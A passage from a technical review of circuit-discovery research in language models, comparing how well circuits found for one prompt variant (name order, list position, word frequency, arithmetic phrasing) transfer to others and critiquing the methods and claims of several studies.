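With EAP-IG, the giver-first circuit has a shortfall of only 0.04 on recipient-first prompts, which is within the noise. The recipient-first circuit has a shortfall of 0.33 on giver-first prompts, but that figure alone is ambiguous. This circuit scores only 0.59 on its own prompts and almost as well on giver-first ones, so it may simply be incomplete.

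Exact patching removes most of this doubt. With it, the recipient-first circuit scores 0.87 on its own prompts but only 0.54 when the order changes, while the giver-first circuit scores above 0.9 on both. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for single prompts fall into clearly separate groups by name order. The transfer results show that one circuit can still work for both orders, at least at this size.

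The larger models were less sensitive to name order. In Llama, the recipient-first circuit scored 0.85 on giver-first prompts, compared with 0.99 for the giver-first circuit, while the giver-first circuit transferred successfully to recipient-first prompts. In Qwen, both circuits transferred.

### The position of an item in a list

Entity binding produced some of the largest failures. In one set of prompts, eight items are in eight boxes, and the variants differ only in which item the final sentence asks about. The table shows three sets of scores for Qwen.

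| Position of the item | Circuit for position 1 | Circuit for position 8 | That position's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found for the first item scores 0.27, while the circuit found for the eighth scores 0.93. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but its table gives 0.80.) The first circuit's score declines gradually up to the seventh position and then drops sharply, so the last item seems to be a special case.

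The circuit for the eighth item works reasonably well everywhere. Its score of 1.22 on the first position means it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. It may therefore leave out a part of the model that normally weakens this preference.

### What one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for one-way transfer. One variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two mechanisms may differ but partly overlap. Their tables suggest a third explanation, that the search sometimes finds a poor circuit.

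Qwen's circuit for three-item lists scored only 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuits for all other list lengths scored from 0.82 to 1.55 on them. The three-item circuit also did badly on every other length. All six pairs that include it therefore count as one-way transfers, although this one weak circuit is enough to explain them. Repeating the search on fresh samples of 600 prompts would show which one-way results persist.

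The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are harder to explain this way, because each circuit performed worse on the other variant's prompts than the circuit found on those prompts. The table gives both shortfalls, with A and B standing for the variants in the order listed.

| Task and model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
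| IOI, GPT-2 small | Names, letters | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| IOI, Llama | Names, letters | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| IOI, Qwen | Names, letters | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| IOI, Llama | Three people, extra sentence | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Entity binding, Qwen | Positions 3, 8 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Entity binding, Qwen | Positions 4, 8 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Entity binding, Llama | Positions 1, 8 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

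Some of these failures are narrow, such as one shortfall of 0.059 against a floor of 0.053 for positions 4 and 8. Changing names to letters broke transfer most consistently, in both directions and in all three models. But this change also alters the sentence structure. The new prompts call the two people "Person X" and "Person Y" and end with "gave a drink to Person", so each name is two words and the model predicts the answer after "Person" instead of "to". A made-up name that fits the original sentence would be a cleaner test of a change in domain.

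### Overlap is a weak guide to transfer

The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits transferred, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did. Two circuits of equal size with these indices share about 70%, 71% and 62% of their edges, respectively. Overlap therefore doesn't distinguish two-way from one-way transfer. It was lower when neither circuit transferred, but that group has only seven pairs.

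Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data had an index of 0.58, compared with 0.026 for random selections of edges. The circuits for most pairs of variants therefore overlap nearly as much as two circuits for the same variant do. Half of the one-way pairs had an index of at least 0.55, which is high enough to give little reason to suspect a problem.

Within a single set of variants, overlap can still indicate how well circuits transfer. For the eight list positions in Qwen, the overlap index is between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions but 0.41 for the first and last, and transfer also weakens as the positions get farther apart.

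Arithmetic circuits can transfer even when they overlap little. In Llama, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:" had an overlap index of 0.35, lower than most pairs that failed to transfer in either direction. The symbolic circuit scored 1.00 on the verbal questions, and the verbal circuit scored 0.90 on the symbolic prompts, compared with 0.93 for the symbolic circuit. The circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap index of 0.36 and transferred without measurable loss.

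The edges that differ between these circuits may be unimportant. The circuits are also large (5% of Llama's edges is roughly 80,000), and the broad contrast with unrelated sums brings in many edges, so each circuit may include the edges needed for either phrasing. Size alone isn't enough, though, since the same arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding.

Transfer was most reliable on sequence completion, where all nine pairs succeeded in both directions and no shortfall exceeded about 0.02. These circuits overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61 on average, depending on the model, which is similar to the overlap in many pairs that failed on other tasks. The sequence completion variants differ only in the length of the pattern to match, so they test a narrower kind of variation than a rewritten sentence would.

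### A transferred circuit that reversed the answer

Failed transfer matters because some researchers use circuits to steer models, by strengthening or patching the components that seem to produce a behaviour. Wu and colleagues give an example from subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. They took the circuits for the senator and teacher prompts compared earlier (Jaccard index 0.126) and tested each on the other prompt.

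The scores below are the probability of the right verb form minus the probability of the wrong one.

| Prompt | Full model | Own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Teachers | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The teachers circuit kept 73% of the full model's score on the senators prompt. In the other direction, the preference reversed. Wu and colleagues describe the aim as encouraging plural verbs, and the transferred circuit led the model to favour singular ones. (Their table lists the singular version of the teachers prompt as the clean one, which would swap the two labels. The preference reverses either way.)

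The score of −0.22 may mean only that the senators circuit failed to carry the relevant information on the teachers prompt. They say that the circuit drives the output in the wrong direction, but a circuit that did nothing would also score below zero. This is because the test holds every edge outside the circuit at its value on the corrupted prompt, which calls for the opposite verb form. GPT-2 small averaged −0.16 on the corrupted agreement prompts of Hanna and colleagues. The teachers prompt's own corrupted score would help to settle which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't list it.

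Under either explanation, relying on the senators circuit to control the verb in the other sentence would give the wrong result. Wu and colleagues conclude that testing an intervention on known templates doesn't guarantee it will have the same effect on new ones. They suggest using the similarity between the templates' circuits as a rough measure of how far to trust an intervention. Judging by Rai and colleagues' results, circuit overlap seems too weak a measure for that purpose. Testing the intervention on templates left out of the circuit search would be a more direct check.

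## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

If two sets of prompts give different circuits, the model may be solving them in different ways. It may also be doing the same computation on both, with the search returning a different one of several subgraphs that can reproduce it. Transfer tests can help distinguish these cases, because interchangeable circuits should work on each other's prompts.

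### Backup heads and replaceable routes

Interchangeable circuits require redundancy, meaning that more than one part of the model can do the same job. The IOI circuit's backup heads are a well-known example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes more generally how other attention heads become more important when researchers ablate one set. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this compensation in several model families on ordinary training text, but it was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot.

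The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components are active all along. They varied the strength λ of an upstream signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (reversed), and measured what a later component contributed to the answer. The results fell close to a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × λ

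Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and γ is −0.6. The component contributes −0.1 when the signal is normal and 0.5 when it is gone. The component seems to start compensating after the ablation, although γ hasn't changed. Most of the evidence comes from true-or-false judgements in four larger models, but seven of the ten IOI heads that could be tested in GPT-2 small also fit this linear relationship, all with a negative γ.

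Ablation can also miss a route the model is using. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) trained two models in which either of two routes could support the answer. Setting one route to zero reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 out of 512 in one model and 6 in the other. But replacing that route's content with content from a different input changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones expected if the model was using the inserted content, compared with 3 and 2 for matched noise.

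Larger pretrained models also show evidence of alternative routes. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) joined the early steps of one path through the layers to the later steps of another. For 35% of prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 33% in Qwen3 8B, at least one such hybrid path restored the right answer.

### How pruning chooses between substitutes

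Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and either one is enough. The table shows how much a circuit's output differs from the full model's when the circuit keeps only some of these edges.

| Edges kept | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B only | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With a threshold of 0.015, ACDC removes edge B on common words and edge A on rare words. The two resulting circuits share no edges (a Jaccard index of 0), but the model uses both A and B on both kinds of word, and either circuit would work on either kind. With a threshold of 0.05, the result depends on the search order, because ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and then has to keep the other.

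ACDC can find different circuits for the same task in the same model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran it repeatedly on IOI in GPT-2 small, keeping the threshold fixed but changing the order in which it visited the heads of each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run, while 608 appeared in at least one.

### Copying common and rare words

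One way to separate the two explanations is to change something about the prompts that shouldn't require a different computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed how common the words were in a copying task whose rule is the same for any words. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones.

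The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each condition, they sampled new words and ran ACDC three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They chose one pruning threshold per model, using only the control condition.

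The four larger models completed at least 92.9% of the prompts correctly in every band. Pythia-70M completed 30% to 67% correctly, so its results are less reliable.

| Model | Jaccard index within a band | Between bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
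| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits of equal size would share about 56% of their edges if they came from the same word-frequency band, and about 54% if they came from different bands. Sampling new words from the same band therefore changes the circuit almost as much as switching bands. The gap is still larger than chance would explain in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps.

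The share of a circuit's edges common to all five conditions falls from 74% in Pythia-70M to 27% in Pythia-1.4B. This drop may not mean that larger models have more specialised circuits, because only about 1% of the edges found in just one condition appeared in all three of that condition's extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to all conditions.

The edges common to all five conditions are not enough to do the task. In Pythia-1.4B, this shared core has an accuracy of 0.12, compared with 0.88 for the complete circuits. Adding the edges found in at least three conditions closes at least 99% of the gap between the core and the complete circuits in the four larger models. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions therefore excludes much of the shared computation, as one would expect if each search returns only some of the edges that can substitute for one another.

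### Transfer efficiency

To test whether a band's additional edges are specialised, the study adds them to the core and measures the gain in accuracy:

boost on a band = accuracy of core plus added edges − accuracy of core alone

transfer efficiency = average boost on the other bands / boost on the edges' own band

An efficiency of 1 means that the edges raise accuracy equally on every band, and a value near 0 means that they raise it only on their own band. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 0.97. The lowest efficiency was 0.81, in Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

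The paper describes the added edges as those found in one condition only, but the researchers probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including those it shares with some of the other bands. In every model, the boost equals the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit, even though the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. If the shared edges were included, we can learn little from this measure about edges unique to one band.

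Whole circuits still transfer well on average. Pythia-1.4B's circuits scored 0.88 on their own band and 0.86 on the others. EAP-IG's circuits had quite different edges from ACDC's (Jaccard indices of 0.28 to 0.60) but transferred similarly well, scoring at most 4.6 percentage points higher on their own band. However, they needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach even half of the model's accuracy.

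### Zeros, means and swapped activations

The own-band advantage was small but statistically significant in all five models. The researchers repeated the test with other replacement values to see whether the advantage came from the ablation. Each cell gives the boost on the same band, then on the other bands.

| Model | Corrupted values | Zeros | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 | 0.115 / 0.099 |
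| Pythia-160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.427 / 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

The paper attributes the advantage to the use of corrupted values, because the advantage disappears with zero ablation and is not significant with mean ablation. This evidence is weak. Zero ablation nearly destroys the circuits in the three largest models, which leaves no boost to compare. With mean ablation, the gap in those models is 0.05 to 0.07, which is larger than with corrupted values but too variable to be significant. Pythia-160M is the only model in which zero ablation gives a clear result, and the advantage does disappear there.

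In another test, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time, and the success rate for copying between bands was within 0.004 of the rate for copying within a band.

These swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, where the last token's activations may already contain the answer. If they do, the swap would work no matter how the model had computed the answer. The swaps therefore show that the bands represent the answer in compatible ways, but not that they compute it in the same way.

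Word frequency does affect how late the model's prediction settles. When the researchers read off the prediction after each layer, it settled at 78% to 90% of the model's depth for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. The extracted circuits showed the same delay as the full models, and its cause is unclear.

### Keeping selected edges or whole components

A circuit can look much better if the test keeps more edges than the search selected. An edge-level test keeps clean activations only on the selected edges. A component-level test, which the paper calls source-level, keeps them on every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a search selects three of a head's hundred outgoing edges, the component-level test keeps the other 97 too.

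The difference was largest for the shared core in Pythia-1.4B. Its accuracy rose from 0.12 with only the selected edges to about 0.97 with all outgoing edges of the same components, an increase of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 22 points.

A component-level test can support a claim about which heads matter, but not one about particular edges. It can also treat two circuits with different edges as the same circuit. In this study, it would have made an incomplete core look like a full explanation of the task.

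### A model with two known mechanisms

Good transfer between bands would mean little if the method could not detect a difference. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it answers from a memorised table and does not use the rest of the prompt.

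Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. This confirmed, before any circuit search, that the two rules used different components.

ACDC's circuits reflected the separation in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average index of 0.789 and an accuracy of 0.999 on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone, and an accuracy of 0.58 on each other's data. Transfer efficiency was −0.06, so the edges found for one rule did not help with the other.

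This control makes it unlikely that the bands use completely separate routes. It is less informative about partial differences, because the two rules depend on different kinds of components. Sentence structures that share most of a circuit and differ in a few steps would be harder to tell apart.

### Subject-verb agreement and the limits of the test

The study repeated its main tests on subject-verb agreement, using sentences with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Only three frequency bands had enough nouns of matching length. Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated extractions from one band, with indices of 0.54 and 0.59 in Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits performed significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points.

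The circuits for both tasks are aggregated over token positions. If rare and common words used the same edge at different tokens, a transferred circuit would keep the edge at all of them, and the study would miss the difference. This risk is smaller, though still present, for the copying prompts, because their clean and corrupted versions differ at only five positions. The study also didn't examine features within a component. The same edge could carry different signals in two bands, much as ACC++ found that GPT-2 small's name movers receive different signals for the two name orders.

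### Which differences survive a transfer test?

Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, but a sentence in which the recipient comes second may give the model different clues. This is consistent with circuits transferring well across word frequencies while some of the 136 pairs tested by Rai and colleagues did not. The losses when circuits are transferred between the first and last items in a list, and between names and letters, are better evidence of different processing than low overlap is.

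One-way transfer needs more careful interpretation, because a circuit may work more widely only because it is larger. This concern applies to the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The high average efficiency doesn't show this difference. The table compares this result with other cases of one-way transfer.

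| Comparison | Direction that works better | Circuit sizes | Does size explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, Pythia-1.4B | Rare to common | 3.2% of edges for the rarest band, 2.5% for the most common | Possibly |
| Copying, Pythia-70M | Rare to common | 29.4% and 31.7% | No, the common words are easier for this model |
| Agreement, four of five Pythia models | Common to rare | No consistent difference | Not in general |
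| IOI name order, GPT-2 small | Giver first to recipient first | Equal | No |
| Senators and teachers, GPT-2 small | Teachers to senators | 754 and 712 edges | Unlikely |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the asymmetry in copying to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges needed for common words. Extracting rare-word and common-word circuits with equal numbers of edges would test this directly.

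In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, every circuit kept the same share of edges, so size can't explain why some circuits transferred in only one direction. For example, a Llama-3.1-8B circuit for adding three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for adding two numbers failed on sums of three. An algorithm had grouped the prompts for these circuits. But the circuits for the hand-written two-number and three-number variants transferred both ways. Circuits of the same size may still not be equally complete, since one for a simple task may reach the fixed share by including edges that hardly matter.

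### How many circuits can perform one task?

The frequency study found overlapping circuits that work equally well. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that share as few edges as possible. Their method learns which edges to keep and penalizes reusing edges from earlier circuits. The test sets every excluded edge to zero and counts an answer as correct if the right name is more probable than the other one.

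Two circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both gave the right name every time but shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46.

They conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task, all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads that respond to damage. The results don't quite establish this. Removing the first circuit lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit worked independently, the model should have been able to use it. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when many other edges are inactive.

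The lenient test also makes alternative circuits easier to find, because more circuits can give the right answer than can match the model's whole output distribution. When Edge Pruning's circuits only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair had a similarity index of 0.06, compared with 0.34 when they had to match the whole distribution.

Twenty searches without the overlap penalty produced circuits of about 987 edges that all shared 20 edges. Random circuits of this size would almost never share even one edge across 20 runs, although Chen and colleagues stress how small the overlap is. A set of 11 recurring edges still produced the right name on more than 90% of prompts, and a path of three edges did so on 86.7%.

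That path runs from the token vectors through the first MLP block and head 7 in layer 10 to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head normally pushes the output away from the correct name. With everything else set to zero, the path may succeed only because the head suppresses the repeated name more strongly than the correct one. The path could then reproduce the right choice without showing how the full model makes it.

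When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they could no longer find a good circuit for the mixed IOI dataset, and average accuracy fell to 52.3%. But they could still find accurate circuits for each name order separately. A set of edges can therefore seem indispensable only because the dataset combines two kinds of prompt.

They also prove that different circuits with the same behaviour should exist. Suppose four edges add 5, 4, 3 and 2 to the score of the right answer. The first and last add 7 together, and so do the middle two, although the pairs share no edges. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the model, so some will inevitably have nearly equal totals. The proof assumes that contributions approximately add up and that the right answer wins by a large enough margin that small errors don't change the outcome. It doesn't show whether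 the model relies on each of these circuits.

Researchers can list every possible circuit in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that gave the right answer every time. On average, each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in 536 different ways.

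The median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, but fell when the network had to learn several logical functions at once, at least up to four. Language models learn many tasks, so we can't infer from these results how many explanations to expect for one behaviour in a large model. Méloux and colleagues add that having several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network.

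### Shared components don't prove a shared mechanism

Different circuits can perform the same computation, and similar circuits can also support different computations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both problems on six tasks in five models. It defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the task's prompts. It then repeated the measurements with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and MLP blocks.

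| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks, which probably do general processing that any prompt needs. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks but varied greatly from prompt to prompt. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

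Two templates can therefore seem to share a mechanism at one level of detail but not at another. Whole components may overlap because every task uses them, and neurons may differ even between two prompts from one task. The scoring method also matters. For the same task, the circuits of whole components found by EAP-IG and by relevance patching, another attribution method, had an index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

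### Can circuit stability predict generalisation?

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, takes differences between circuits as a sign that a model hasn't learned a general rule. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Sun scores every edge and measures a circuit's stability by the rank correlation between the scores for different kinds of problem.

For addition in Gemma-2-2B, Sun compared 64 kinds of problem, defined by the number of digits in each number. The rankings formed about five families, with separate families for problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change their sum, but in some cases it changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 points.

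It isn't always bad for circuits to change with the prompt. In expressions made only of "true", "false" and "not", parentheses don't change the answer, yet adding them changed the circuits in phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and lowered its performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The circuits differed there too, but the model's performance was more stable.

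Sun accepts that different circuits may carry out the same algorithm but counts this against the model, arguing that duplicate mechanisms make it more complex than necessary. The copying study shows a difficulty with this view, because Pythia-1.4B copied words of every frequency almost perfectly even though its circuits varied a great deal.

Low accuracy could also make circuits less stable. If a model often fails on one kind of sum, its edge scores come partly from problems it gets wrong, which could change the ranking of edges even if the underlying procedure is the same. Comparing only problems that the model solves correctly, and testing each circuit on the other circuits' problems, would help to distinguish a different algorithm from a failure of the same one.

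## What happens when prompts with different circuits are averaged, and can they be separated?

Researchers can compare circuits for different kinds of prompt only if they search for each kind's circuit separately. More often, they average edge scores over a whole dataset and extract one circuit, whether or not the model handles all prompts the same way.

### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues tested an extreme case of averaging by mixing prompts from two tasks. They held the total at 600 prompts, ran EAP-IG, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on adding two numbers and on entity binding, where the model looks up which item is in a box.

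| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. It also does better on entity binding than the circuit found on entity binding alone. This is possible because EAP-IG scores edges one at a time, so the top-scoring 5% aren't necessarily the most faithful set of that size.

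Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% are in both tasks' own circuits, 15% are only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% are only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges and 83% of the entity binding circuit's. It is as faithful on arithmetic as the arithmetic circuit, with fewer than half of that circuit's edges, which suggests that the rest were mostly unnecessary and that a circuit of this size can also perform a second task.

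The split may be uneven because important edges score higher on one task than on the other. If they typically score 2 on entity binding and 0.5 on arithmetic, their averages over an even mixture are 1 and 0.25, so entity binding edges make up most of the circuit even though each task has the same number of prompts.

A circuit can have high faithfulness whether it contains one mechanism or two, because faithfulness only measures whether the circuit's output matches the full model's. On an arithmetic prompt, the arithmetic edges can produce the sum while the entity binding edges contribute nothing, and the reverse can happen on an entity binding prompt. A single mechanism shared by the two tasks could get the same scores. A better test would be to remove the edges found in only one task's circuit and check whether the other task is unaffected.

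The result also holds for other pairs of tasks. With EAP-IG, Rai and colleagues tried ten combinations of model and task pair, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Exact patching gave a similar pattern for the same pair. Even when IOI made up only 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's own faithfulness.

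A circuit found from a mix of two tasks can also perform poorly on one of them. When Rai and colleagues used EAP instead of EAP-IG on arithmetic and entity binding, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, even though it contained 73% of the edges in the circuit found for entity binding alone. That circuit scored 0.49.

### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose separating the prompts before averaging their scores, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. The search method stays the same, but it runs once for each group and returns several circuits. Their version of the grouping step uses clustering:

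1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG. Each prompt now has a list of scores, with about 32,000 entries in GPT-2 small and more than a million in Llama-3.1-8B.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score. Replace the scores of those edges with 1 and all others with 0.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most.
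4. Group the compressed lists with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each prompt to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
5. Average the original scores within each group and extract a circuit from each average.

Suppose a prompt gives five edges absolute scores of 60, 30, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The top two hold 90% of the total and the top three hold 99.5%, so the second step turns the scores into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. A prompt with scores of 30, 60, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets the same list. The step therefore discards how strongly a prompt uses each edge, though Rai and colleagues report similar results without it.

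The algorithm also needs a value for k, the number of clusters. For mixtures of several tasks, they chose k with the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the prompts cluster with how tightly random points would. The result depends on the details of the method. On the mixture for Qwen2.5-7B, four versions of the clustering gave 7, 8, 12 and 13 groups.

Low overlap between the resulting circuits would be weak evidence of different mechanisms, because the clustering separates prompts with different edge scores. Rai and colleagues therefore tested each circuit on held-out prompts. They also split the prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and extracted a circuit from each group.

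### How well the groups match the prompts

In all three models, clustering produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task, without using the task labels. In GPT-2 small, there were four groups of IOI prompts and three of sequence completion prompts. The sequence completion circuits were highly faithful on their own task but had close to zero faithfulness on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse. The random groups each contained both tasks, and their circuits worked on both.

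This is an easy test, however, because prompts from different tasks differ in format, vocabulary and how the researchers corrupted them. Any of these differences can change the edge scores.

Variants of the same task are harder to separate. Rai and colleagues looked first at the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit had transferred to the other variant. They set the number of clusters, k, to the known number of variants because the gap statistic produced far too many clusters here, typically ten when there were two or three variants. The results therefore show what the clustering can find when the number of clusters is already known.

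| Measure, for the seven pairs | Clustered groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| IOI prompts in a group dominated by their variant | 100% | 50% expected |
| Entity binding prompts in a group dominated by their variant | 87–99% | 50% expected |
| Pairs whose circuits clearly divide by variant in the faithfulness test | 4 | 2 |

Clustering also produced a weaker division in a fifth pair. The groups match the variants much better than chance, but there is less evidence that their circuits behave differently. Four pairs against two is a small difference, and a random split can easily produce circuits that seem specialised.

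For the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit had transferred, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. This is partly expected, since two variants with interchangeable circuits have no boundary to find. But in most of these pairs, circuits had transferred in only one direction, so the method may also miss partial differences.

The groups fit several earlier findings. GPT-2 small's active IOI sentences split roughly by name order, as they did when ACC++ traced single prompts, while in Qwen and Llama both orders fell into one group. For questions about a list of eight items, the clustering isolated the first and last positions and mixed most of the middle ones. Some changes in wording did not affect the grouping. For example, prompts that separated the list items with commas and prompts that used full stops were spread evenly over the same groups.

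Even a perfect split doesn't prove that the variants need different circuits. In Llama, the clustering exactly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, and sums in symbols from sums in words. But the circuits for these variants had transferred to each other with almost no loss. The groups are best treated as hypotheses, as Rai and colleagues say, and a transfer test can check them. Assigning a new prompt to one of the groups is still an open problem.

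### Keeping only the edges that recur

Consensus methods instead combine several circuits into one by keeping the edges that appear in all or most of them, assuming the rest are noise.

*CIRCUS* applies this idea to the settings of the search. It starts from the attribution graph of one prompt, whose nodes are learned features instead of whole heads, and prunes it with several combinations of thresholds for nodes and edges. Each edge then gets a stability score:

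stability = number of settings that keep the edge / number of settings

Edges with a stability of 1 form the core. The method labels edges with a stability of at least 0.5 as contingent, meaning they may belong to alternative routes, and rejects the rest as noise.

If each setting is stricter than the last, the consensus (the edges that survive every setting) is the same as the strictest setting's edges, and the other settings add nothing. In a test with three such settings, the consensus matched a single setting on all 50 prompts. The paper therefore combines strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds, and lenient node thresholds with strict edge thresholds. With nine settings chosen this way, the consensus matched a single setting on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

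The core was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that appeared under any setting, but held 81% of the total absolute edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. In a patching test, copying the core's activations from a prompt with a different answer moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 34.2 for all the nodes that appeared under any setting. The core therefore accounts for only 57% of the patching effect, so some of the components it omits also affect the output.

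*The Parliament in the Model*, Parekh's account for a general audience, says the method varies the prompts and the attribution method as well as the thresholds, and keeps edges found in more than half of the runs. But the paper's experiments varied only the thresholds, and the core included only edges found at every setting. The experiments therefore can't show which edges would survive a change of prompts.

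Other methods do vote across samples of the data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) ran its search on 1,000 random subsamples and kept the neurons that appeared in more than half of the resulting circuits. The combined circuit was more accurate than one from a single run. Leaving out neurons with a split vote improved accuracy further and made the circuits smaller. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends a majority vote over at least three extractions, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.

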